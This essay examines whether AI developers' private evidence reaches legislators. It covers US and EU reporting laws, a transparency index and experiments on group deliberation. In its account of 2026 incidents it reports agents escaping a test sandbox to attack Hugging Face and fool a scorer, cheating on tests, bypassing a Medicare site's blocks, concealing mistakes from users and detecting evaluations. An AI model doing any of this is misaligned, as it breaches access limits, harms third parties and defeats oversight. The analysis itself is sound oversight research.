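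The best reply to the rest of their argument is Bagg's earlier paper, *The Power of the Multitude*. Bagg accepts that voters are often ignorant and finds the theorems of epistemic democrats unconvincing. He defends elections and universal suffrage because they make it harder for people in power to entrench themselves and use the state for their own ends. Rulers who select their successors on merit can define merit to suit their allies. If voters have to pass a test of competence, a party with a small majority can design the test to exclude its opponents' supporters. The friendlier electorate that results can then help the party redesign the test later.

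This reply is especially damaging to Porter and Gibbons because they count permanent, worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe. An experiment that let its rulers entrench themselves would add to the risk Porter and Gibbons want to reduce, and it would be hard to end if it failed. They can answer that their principles forbid any system that violates the other liberties. But Bagg argues that such limits erode unless an organised opposition with a chance of winning power has a reason to defend them.

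The record of existing governments doesn't settle the dispute. *Democratic resilience*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that democracies have generally managed crises better than non-democracies in recent decades, but Porter and Gibbons are interested in systems that nobody has tried. Špecián, in *Democracy and Anthropic Risk*, points out that many untried systems are democratic. He suggests running online tests of new ways to make collective decisions, because failures there would do less harm. Societies could learn a lot from these tests before they had any need to give up equal votes.

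Bagg doesn't object to expert agencies, and says that successful democracies rely on them. But his argument counts against letting only the government's appointees see secret evidence, since before an election they could release only the parts that suited them. Giving opposition legislators the same access would make this selective release harder.

### What current laws send to whom

SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, combines publication with confidential reporting. Most of the confidential reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

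New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes in more detail how developers can comply.

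| Arrangement | Evidence | Recipient | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, new models | Summary of the developer's risk assessments and their results | Everyone | By release | The summary, except for redactions |
| SB 53, internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Nothing |
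| SB 53, incidents | Description of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not the report itself |
| RAISE Act, incidents | Description of a safety incident | State of New York | 72 hours | The developer's safety framework |
| EU code, new models | Report on the model's risks and safeguards | AI Office | Normally by release | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
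| EU code, incidents | Description of a serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No automatic publication |

The information that reaches the public under SB 53 depends heavily on the developer. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one ran far more tests than the other.

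Suppose the five-to-one result from the vote on training runs comes from a test of a model that a large developer uses only internally. The California Legislature defined critical safety incidents mostly as events that have already caused harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but not if it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The developer therefore wouldn't have to report the result within 15 days, as it would a critical safety incident.

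The result should instead appear in the developer's next summary for the Office of Emergency Services, perhaps three months later. Only staff with a specific need to know may read it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), state officials may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government. The statute also lets them share employees' warnings, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries about internal use.

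The evidence could therefore reach the state in time without reaching the legislators who vote on the training runs. The legislators could change that without publishing anything dangerous by requiring the Office to tell them how strongly the summaries indicate danger and how reliable the underlying tests are.

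## How much evidence about AI risk only the developers hold

Confidential reports help legislators only if they contain something outsiders couldn't have found out themselves. The argument that firms owe the public their evidence likewise assumes that firms hold some evidence nobody else has. How much they hold alone depends on the kind of evidence. A developer has little advantage over a hospital in noticing the hospital's own accidents, but it has a very large advantage over outsiders in knowing how its next model behaved in training last week.

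### Who can obtain which evidence

| Evidence | Who has it first | How others can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of unreleased models | The developer and any evaluators it admits | From them, or by testing the model after release |
| Behaviour in training and internal use | The developer | From the developer or its staff |
| How much of the firm's own research AI does | The developer | From the developer or its staff |
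| Tests of released models | The developer, then anyone with access | By running the tests |
| Incidents outside the firm | Whoever notices first | From victims, researchers, journalists or the developer |

Nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, mentions preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Until OpenAI announced the finished model on 3 September, outsiders knew of the possible danger only because the company had told them.

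Developers never release some models, so outsiders don't get to test them. Two models took part in a July attack on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. The one that led the attack was a research prototype for internal use only, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

By using a model, a developer can also learn things that its tests don't reveal. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had not captured. Outsiders can't repeat that observation unless they can watch the same model doing similar work.

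Outsiders have even more difficulty finding out how far AI has taken over a firm's own research. Models that speed up research could bring the next, more dangerous model sooner than legislators expect. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI gave rapid progress in its internal research as one reason for strengthening its safeguards urgently. Outsiders may notice that new models are coming out faster, but more staff or more computing power could also explain that. To separate these causes, someone has to see how staff and models divide the work. A firm can publish a figure for AI's share, but the figure depends on what the firm counts as AI's work, and nobody can check it without the firm's records.

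### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual attempt to measure how much developers publish about their general-purpose models. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them out of 100. Their criteria cover the resources used to build a company's main model, the model itself, and its use after release. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies reported on their own practices. The researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, and gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

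| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The overall average was about 41, but the top three developers raised it, and they sell mainly to other businesses and are not known for the most capable models. The other ten, which include the developers that matter most here, averaged about 30.

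The overall average was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The latest fall may be partly due to the new edition's different criteria and companies, so it doesn't measure exactly how much less open the industry has become. But most companies that Wan and colleagues scored in both 2024 and the new edition lost points. Meta lost 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Some companies had stopped publishing facts they used to publish.

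Wan and colleagues found that companies are most secretive about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Secrecy about how people use the models weakens the claim that ordinary citizens can pool their own experience. A nurse may notice a mistake in what a chatbot told her, but only the company can search everyone's conversations for the same mistake.

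Companies were more open about the results of tests for abilities and risks, though they often said too little about their methods for others to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions in a safety test may pass it without being safe. xAI and Midjourney published nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

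The index is only a rough guide to private evidence about danger. A firm could score 90 while leaving out its one alarming result, or lose many points for secrecy about matters that have little to do with danger, such as energy use. The index covers models that were already available to the public, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. By the autumn of 2026 both companies had much newer models, and the index doesn't cover what they had learned from testing those.

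More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated members of its advisory panel. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the experts found that developers often keep key information proprietary, and that tests before release don't always predict how a model will behave in the real world. A press release carried by AAP adds that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

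These findings suggest that the developers' advantage is growing. Outside researchers rely heavily on tests, which become less informative as models learn to recognise them. Developers' own tests have the same problem, but developers also have records of what their models did during training and on ordinary work inside the company.

### Who knew what in the incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long developers' records can stay private. The incidents involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

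Hugging Face learned of the attack on its systems before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills when they broke out of the test environment. Forlini reports that the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 or 17 July (accounts differ) to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI.

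An internal alert on 19 July pointed OpenAI towards its own agents. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

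For several days, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, while OpenAI had the attacker's records and didn't know what they meant. Their evidence was complementary, in Dietrich and Spiekermann's sense. Hugging Face published an in-depth report on 29 July, when OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI didn't publish its full report until 26 August.

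Independent researchers found the next case. From late May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating in tests. The posts were public, but according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, the researchers found them only in August. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day (The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026).

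OpenAI said it had seen the episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, and as similar to cases it had already shared. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the episode differs from the attack on Hugging Face, which had security consequences for another company. But OpenAI alone decided that the public didn't need to hear about it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that the European Commission had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. She also reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, the American congressman Pat Ryan and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan complained that the company had refused to answer.

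In the third case, outsiders might never have noticed anything. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got past the blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November:

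- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review that covered billions of past runs.
- On 10 September, the company emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff saw the email.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the weakness and took the website offline.
- On 19 September, the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

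OpenAI emailed an agency about a breach 84 days after it happened, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI itself had apparently not noticed the breach for nearly eight of those twelve weeks. It said it spent the remaining four "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it should have informed those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

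The government also caused delays. The email's contents took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. On 18 September, an official at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. The Prime Minister told the public about the breach in late September, after both the company and the authorities had known about it for some time.

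OpenAI had meanwhile begun to publish incidents voluntarily. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases. The discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* imply delays of about 5 to 16 weeks before publication. One of the incidents had happened in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI said it had often waited until it could collect several cases in one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, so the delays don't necessarily mean it was trying to hide bad news.

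The Medicare breach was not among the six cases, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. Tom's Hardware suggests this was because the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a slower track. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI now aims to publish simpler cases within 6 or 12 business days but sets no timetable for complex ones. The targets would be a large improvement if the company meets them, but they don't apply to incidents like the Medicare breach.

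Other developers have also been slow to disclose incidents. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI took months. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's 30 July disclosure covered breaches of three organisations during tests going back to April. The evidence about Google is weaker. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, says that Google's Gemini got into three real companies' systems during a test in May, and Google apparently confirmed this only in September, after press reports. The report also calls this the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account.

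| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Hugging Face |
| German wiki | From late May | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters | 4 September | Researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | Late September | Australian government |
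| OpenAI's six reports | October 2025 onwards | 25 May to 9 August, for those with known dates | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's test | May | Unclear | September | Press |

Incidents in the outside world can go unnoticed, even by their victims. Of the first three cases, the victim detected one, researchers took about three months to find another, and the victim of the third noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the table can't include any that nobody has discovered or disclosed. But OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. If many of them had noticed nothing, even evidence on a victim's own computers can in practice be known only to the developer.

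Developers also hold evidence that they haven't read. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents. In Dye's model only the public is unsure what evidence the firm has, but OpenAI was unsure too, even though nobody else could search the data.

Developers also hold the evidence needed to check reassuring claims. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no incidents involving Australian government websites. That is reassuring if Anthropic searched thoroughly, but outsiders can't tell whether it did without access to its records.

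### What evaluators and open models reveal

OpenAI gave some of its records of the Hugging Face attack to two outside organisations, METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). Their 91-page analysis found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The press had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the agents could already produce answers.

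The researchers who studied the German wiki had only what the agents had posted there. They could establish what the agents had done, but they wrote that the chains of thought would probably have revealed much more about the agents' motives and strategy. Motives matter for decisions about future models because a model that cheats only when a task is impossible calls for different precautions from one that cheats whenever it can.

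The Hugging Face review still depended on what OpenAI chose to share. The company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led up to the attack had begun in May. Such reviews may also become less useful to the public if even the developer can no longer see why its model misbehaves. Nolan reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's chain of thought can reveal about possible misbehaviour. To its credit, the company published this finding.

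Outsiders can study a model without waiting for an incident. The UK government's AI Security Institute and METR run their own tests on models, in some cases before release. Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. The public can learn a good deal from these sources about what released models can do, but less about how common a problem is inside the company. For example, one of OpenAI's six reports describes a model that inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work. That fault would be frequent if the model wrote 1,000 summaries and very rare if it wrote 10 million. OpenAI warned readers not to infer from its reports how often misalignment occurs.

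Outsiders can study open-weight models more freely. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run a model, remove its safeguards and test it without permission. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. If a closed model can help with a cyberattack, researchers will probably be able to demonstrate something similar on an open model before long.

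Testing open models tells outsiders more about the abilities of closed models than about their habits. Models of similar ability, trained in different ways, might differ greatly in how often they conceal mistakes, so testing one company's open model won't show whether another company's closed model conceals them. Publishing a model's parameters also doesn't give outsiders access to the rest of a company's records. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all released the parameters of their main models, yet they averaged only 30 in the transparency index.

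### Evidence that arrives months late

Evidence about what the leading models can do is mostly private for months, until the models are released and outsiders can test them. Comparable open-weight models follow fairly soon. Records of training, internal use and a firm's own research, along with test results on models that are never released, stay private unless the firm or its staff release them. Incidents in the outside world can become public within days or stay hidden indefinitely, depending on whether anyone notices.

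When abilities improve steadily, a delay of a few months arguably does little harm, because outsiders can study the models of four months ago and work out roughly what today's can do. This argument is much weaker for changes in behaviour that depart from the trend. Nobody could have predicted from rising test scores that about 700 agents would join an attack on another company in July 2026.

How much harm a delay does also depends on the decision. Suppose a legislature permits a class of training runs for a year, and the risk of disaster is spread evenly over that year. If an alarming result reaches the legislature four months late, a third of the risk has already passed, but a halt can still prevent the rest. If the permission covers a single run that lasts four months, the same result arrives when the run is over. (These numbers are invented.)

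Developers also keep producing new models. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI discovered on 9 July that many copies of the model were writing themselves instructions to conceal mistakes from users. OpenAI published the finding on 16 September. By then it had released that model and announced Astra, and it had new private results about Astra. If every model's results become public four months late, the public eventually sees them all but always lacks those for the newest models, which are usually the most capable.

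None of this proves that a developer holds decisive evidence at any given moment. But OpenAI's conduct suggests that such evidence can change a decision. After the Hugging Face attack and the early results on Astra, it briefly paused some training to add safeguards. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports the company's September statement that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the frontier developers can examine for themselves. OpenAI has a commercial interest in denying this, which makes the admission more credible.

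A legislature could deal with some of the delay by refusing permission for each new training run until outsiders had tested the previous model, though this would postpone any benefits of the run by several months. But it would not learn by waiting how often a model misbehaved in training or how much of a firm's research AI now does, because those facts don't become public with time.

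## Whether groups decide better once private evidence reaches them

If a developer's records reached a legislature in time, they would improve its decision only if legislators understood them and voted differently as a result. Studies of how evidence affects groups can test whether people learn facts, whether they change their minds, and whether their decision improves, which a researcher can show only by comparing it with an independent standard. A legislator could learn how a safety test works and keep the same opinion, or switch sides because a witness was charming. Laboratory experiments can often measure all three outcomes because the experimenter knows the right answer. Studies of real publics rarely measure more than learning and changes of mind.

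### When each member knows a different part

Psychologists have studied private evidence with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the best option becomes clear only when group members pool what each alone knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had students in groups of four choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the rest were neutral.

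In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and no two members read the same two. These groups still had all the facts between them, and members were warned in the instructions that others might know things they didn't. In one version, every member's material made B look best. In another, two members had material that favoured B and the other two had material that favoured C.

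| What members read | Members who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% |
| Different parts, all favouring B | 25% | 24% |
| Different parts, split between B and C | 21% | 12% |

Only seven of the 38 groups with divided information chose A, and all seven included at least two members who preferred him from the start. Discussion did little to correct the other groups. Afterwards, their members remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which every member had read beforehand, but no more of his bad ones.

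Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. If, for illustration, each person mentions any given fact she knows 30% of the time, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. Stasser and Titus expected groups split between B and C to search their evidence more thoroughly, much as disagreement prompts disclosure in Ding and Pivato's model. Those groups did no better, but there were only 17 of them, so the comparison is weak.

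Later studies had similar results. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

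This is good evidence that decisions improve, by a limited standard, when everyone has all the information before the discussion starts. Stasser and Titus call A the best candidate because the full set of facts favours him, which matches the ideal reading of the evidence in Dietrich and List's model. They don't claim that he would have made the best president.

The experiments also show that adding an informed person to a group may not be enough. Suppose a parliamentary committee invites a developer's engineer to join its discussion, and she alone knows about an alarming test. Even if she is honest and the committee wants to decide well, her result can get lost among what everybody already knows. The committee would do better to send the result to every member before any of them forms an opinion. A single striking test would probably attract more attention than one of 48 facts about a student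 politician, so the problem is likely to be worse for weak results that matter only in combination.

### Talking about facts that few people know

Stasser and Titus handed out all the evidence, but in most public debates people bring whatever they happen to know. *Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) studied this situation with 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh, who voted in groups of five on whether statements were true or false. Half of the 32 statements were facts, mostly about policy, and half were claims by politicians that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had rated. Members could earn $1 each time their group's majority was right. Some groups voted without talking, and others could first exchange messages for up to three minutes.

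The groups that talked were right about 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for the silent ones. But the benefit depended on how hard the statement was. Burdea and Woon classed a statement as easy if more than 60% of students leaned towards the right answer beforehand, and as hard if fewer than 40% did.

| Statements | Single votes, no chat | Group decisions, no chat | Single votes, chat | Group decisions, chat |
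|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

Without chat, the results are close to what Condorcet's formula predicts. Five independent voters reach a correct majority 92% of the time if each is right 77% of the time, and about 20% of the time if each is right 33% of the time.

With chat, the majority was hardly more accurate than a single vote. Between 65% and 70% of these groups voted unanimously, compared with 15% to 20% of the silent ones, and a majority vote adds little when all five people vote the same way. On easy statements, discussion made each student's vote slightly more accurate but the groups less accurate, because members outvoted one another's mistakes less often. Burdea and Woon suggest instead that chat may spread doubt and push groups towards guessing, although they note that this doesn't fit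 the results for statements of medium difficulty well.

The effect of discussion varied widely between statements. After chatting, every group correctly rejected the claim that the 1896 Olympics took place in Rome, but every group also rejected a senator's claim that 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks on gun sales, which PolitiFact had rated true. Some discussions contained no evidence. In one, about a false statement on illegal immigration, four students each said they had answered "true", and the chat ended there.

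Burdea and Woon also measured learning separately from changes of mind. Before the group task, and again after seeing how the others had voted, students said how likely each statement was to be true. Discussion led students to give less weight to their earlier opinions, but it made their beliefs more accurate only on hard statements. On those, students who had chatted finally put an average probability of 43% on the right answer, compared with 36% for those who hadn't. On easy statements, both averages were 73%.

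Discussion doubled the groups' success on hard statements without new outside evidence, but the groups were still wrong more often than right. A legislature voting on training runs would face a hard question in this sense if the public evidence were misleading. Discussion would probably help, but might well leave most legislators with the wrong answer. They also couldn't tell whether the question was hard, since Burdea and Woon needed the right answers to identify the hard statements.

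### When informed people have a reason to lie

The students in Pittsburgh all gained from a correct decision, but a developer may gain from a mistaken one. Brandts, Gerhards and Mechtenberg (2022), in *Deliberative structures and their impact on voting under economic conflict*, built this kind of conflict of interest into a voting game with 468 students in Hamburg. Each group had three informed and three uninformed players. They voted on three policies whose payoffs depended on which of two equally likely states was true. Each informed player received a private hint about the true state, and the hint was right 70% of the time.

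In one state, everybody's interests coincide, and policy A pays each player 20 points. In the other state, they conflict:

| Policy | Each informed player | Each uninformed player |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 20 |

Suppose the hints correctly indicate a conflict. If the informed players admit it, selfish uninformed players will vote for C while the informed vote for B. The computer breaks the tie at random, so each informed player expects 10 points. If the informed players instead claim that everyone's interests coincide, and the others believe them, the tie is between A and B and each informed player expects 15 points. The lie lowers each uninformed player's expected payoff from 15 points to 5.

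Brandts and colleagues compared three kinds of discussion. When most of their hints pointed to a conflict, informed players lied in 11% of cases if only they could write messages, 22% if all six players could write, and 35% if the informed could first talk among themselves in private and then address everybody. Informed players were more honest than pure self-interest would predict, but both honesty and trust declined over the 20 rounds. With each round, uninformed players who were told that everybody's interests coincided became about 2.3 percentage points less likely to vote for A.

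Company representatives normally agree on what to say before they speak to legislators, so the version of the game with a private talk best matches a developer's situation. In other respects, the game made lying easier than it is for a company, because the uninformed players could not check what they heard and the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, which kept anyone from building a reputation. The results therefore apply better to a developer's assurances than to test results that an auditor can verify.

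Uninformed players voted for the policy with the highest total payoff more often in all three kinds of discussion than when nobody could talk, and most often when all six players could write. However, according to the abstract of an earlier working-paper version by Brandts and colleagues, differences in total expected earnings were not statistically significant, and animosity grew between the two sides. In the published results, rude messages from informed players made uninformed players less cooperative, and informed players became more likely to lie after a previous lie had worked.

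Whether a group has decided well also depends on the standard used. In the conflict state, B has the highest total payoff, 90 points against 60 for C, but it gives uninformed players only half as many points as C does. If an uninformed player learns the truth and votes for C, her vote counts as inefficient even though she has understood her situation correctly.

### What citizens learn in deliberative polls

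The deliberative poll is the nearest thing to these experiments outside the laboratory. Its organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them briefing material, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree, then survey them again. Texas electricity companies sponsored eight such polls between 1996 and 1998 on how to meet future demand. Committees that included environmental and consumer groups checked the briefing material. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

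South Korea's government used a similar method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. Supporters and opponents both contributed to the briefing material and spoke to the participants. In the first survey, about 37% of the 471 citizens who completed the process wanted to resume construction, 28% wanted to stop it, and the rest were undecided. By the end, almost 60% wanted to resume, and the government did so. A slight majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in general, so the participants had treated the fate of these two reactors as separate from the wider policy.

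These citizens changed their minds, and the Korean participants' scores on a factual quiz also rose. Neither result shows that their decisions improved, because the choice about the reactors depended on safety, costs and values, and nobody had a correct answer to compare it with. The quiz measured only whether people had absorbed what the organisers gave them, so scores would have risen just as much if a company had kept an alarming inspection report out of the briefing material.

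Discussion can also change opinions on questions that have no correct answer. In *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) had groups talk before deciding how to divide money and found that the discussions made people's preferences more moderate. A shift of opinion after an assembly on technology is therefore weak evidence that participants have come closer to the truth.

Deliberative polls have also covered AI. In 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a forum about chatbots, with about 1,500 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. One subject was how far chatbots should behave like humans, which ordinary people can judge quite well from their own values and experience. An assembly on whether to permit a new kind of training run would depend much more on its briefing material, and the developers would have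 to supply some of the most important facts.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

A different kind of test is to look at what happened after a law forced firms to reveal their evidence. A well-known example is the Toxics Release Inventory in the United States. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. The law doesn't require them to release less. The government published the first national figures in 1989.

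Firms responded quickly, and Monsanto's chief executive promised in 1988, just before the first reports were due, to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out, so investors had evidently learned something from them. Members of Congress cited the figures in the debates that led to stricter air pollution rules in 1990. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

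Researchers dispute how much of that fall was real and how much the inventory caused. Factories report their own estimates, and they can lower a figure by changing how they calculate it. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. The two didn't always match, and the reports for lead and nitric acid looked particularly doubtful. A factory may also stop reporting a chemical once it uses less than a set amount, even if it still releases some. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. The stricter air pollution rules took effect during the same period, and because the inventory covered the whole country from the start, researchers had no similar American factories outside it to use as a comparison.

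A fall in the total weight of releases also doesn't prove that people were safer, because a factory could lower its total by replacing a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a very toxic one.

The inventory therefore supports the claim that compelled disclosure informs people and leads some of them to act. The evidence that disclosure reduced pollution is fairly good but leaves the size of the effect uncertain, and the evidence on harm to health is weaker. Much of the pressure came from investors, local campaigners and embarrassed managers, who didn't need to win a vote. Disclosure by AI developers might have similar effects that the models of voting and discussion leave out. But those people could compare factories because every report used the same unit. AI safety tests have no common unit like the pound, so a law that let each developer choose its own tests would make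 developers much harder to compare.

### When a public report gets too much weight

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) that a truthful public report can leave people worse off. In their model, everybody has a private observation of some fact and sees the same public report. Each person wants her estimate to be close to both the truth and other people's estimates. The public report helps her predict what others will estimate, so she relies on it more than its accuracy justifies.

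Let α be the precision of the public report and β the precision of each private observation, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Let r, between 0 and 1, be how much people care about matching others rather than being right. Each person then gives the public report a weight of

w = α / [α + β(1 − r)].

If she cared only about the truth, r would be 0 and the weight would be α/(α + β). Suppose that r is 0.75 and that the report is an eighth as precise as a private observation. The report should get a weight of one ninth but gets one third. The average squared error is then a third larger than without any report, because everybody shares the report's error.

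Morris and Shin's conditions for harm are quite restrictive, as Lars Svensson pointed out in a 2006 comment. People must care more about matching others than about being right, so r must exceed one half. Even then, making the report slightly more precise does harm only if

α < β(1 − r)(2r − 1).

The right-hand side is never more than β/8, so the inequality can hold only if a private observation is more than eight times as precise as the report. A report that is at least as precise as a private observation is always better than no report. The model also assumes that society gains nothing when people's estimates agree. If agreement were useful in itself, the case against publishing would be weaker.

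These conditions almost certainly fail for an unreleased AI model. Voters have practically no private observations of it, so even a mediocre report from the developer would be more precise. They also have little reason to match one another in a secret ballot, though politicians and investors often want to do what others are doing. The warning is more relevant to AI tools that many people already use. If hospital managers each know a good deal about how a diagnostic tool performs on their own wards, and none wants to decide differently from the others, a vague national report could make their decisions worse. Publishing more precise figures would be a better remedy than publishing nothing.

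### From small groups to electorates

Hidden-profile experiments resemble a parliamentary committee much more than a referendum. In these experiments, every member of a small group, such as five students with three minutes to talk, hears everything said, knows that her vote counts, and has nothing else to do. Most voters will never read a developer's report, and they have less reason to try because one vote almost never decides a national election.

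How well people know one another may matter too. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a case to solve. When everybody had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit. When some crucial clues were known to only one member, groups that included people who knew each other did better. Gruenfeld and colleagues found that strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew one another pooled their information. Most voters are strangers to one another, which is a reason to doubt that they would pool private evidence well, but electorates also have journalists, whose job is to report what most people don't yet know.

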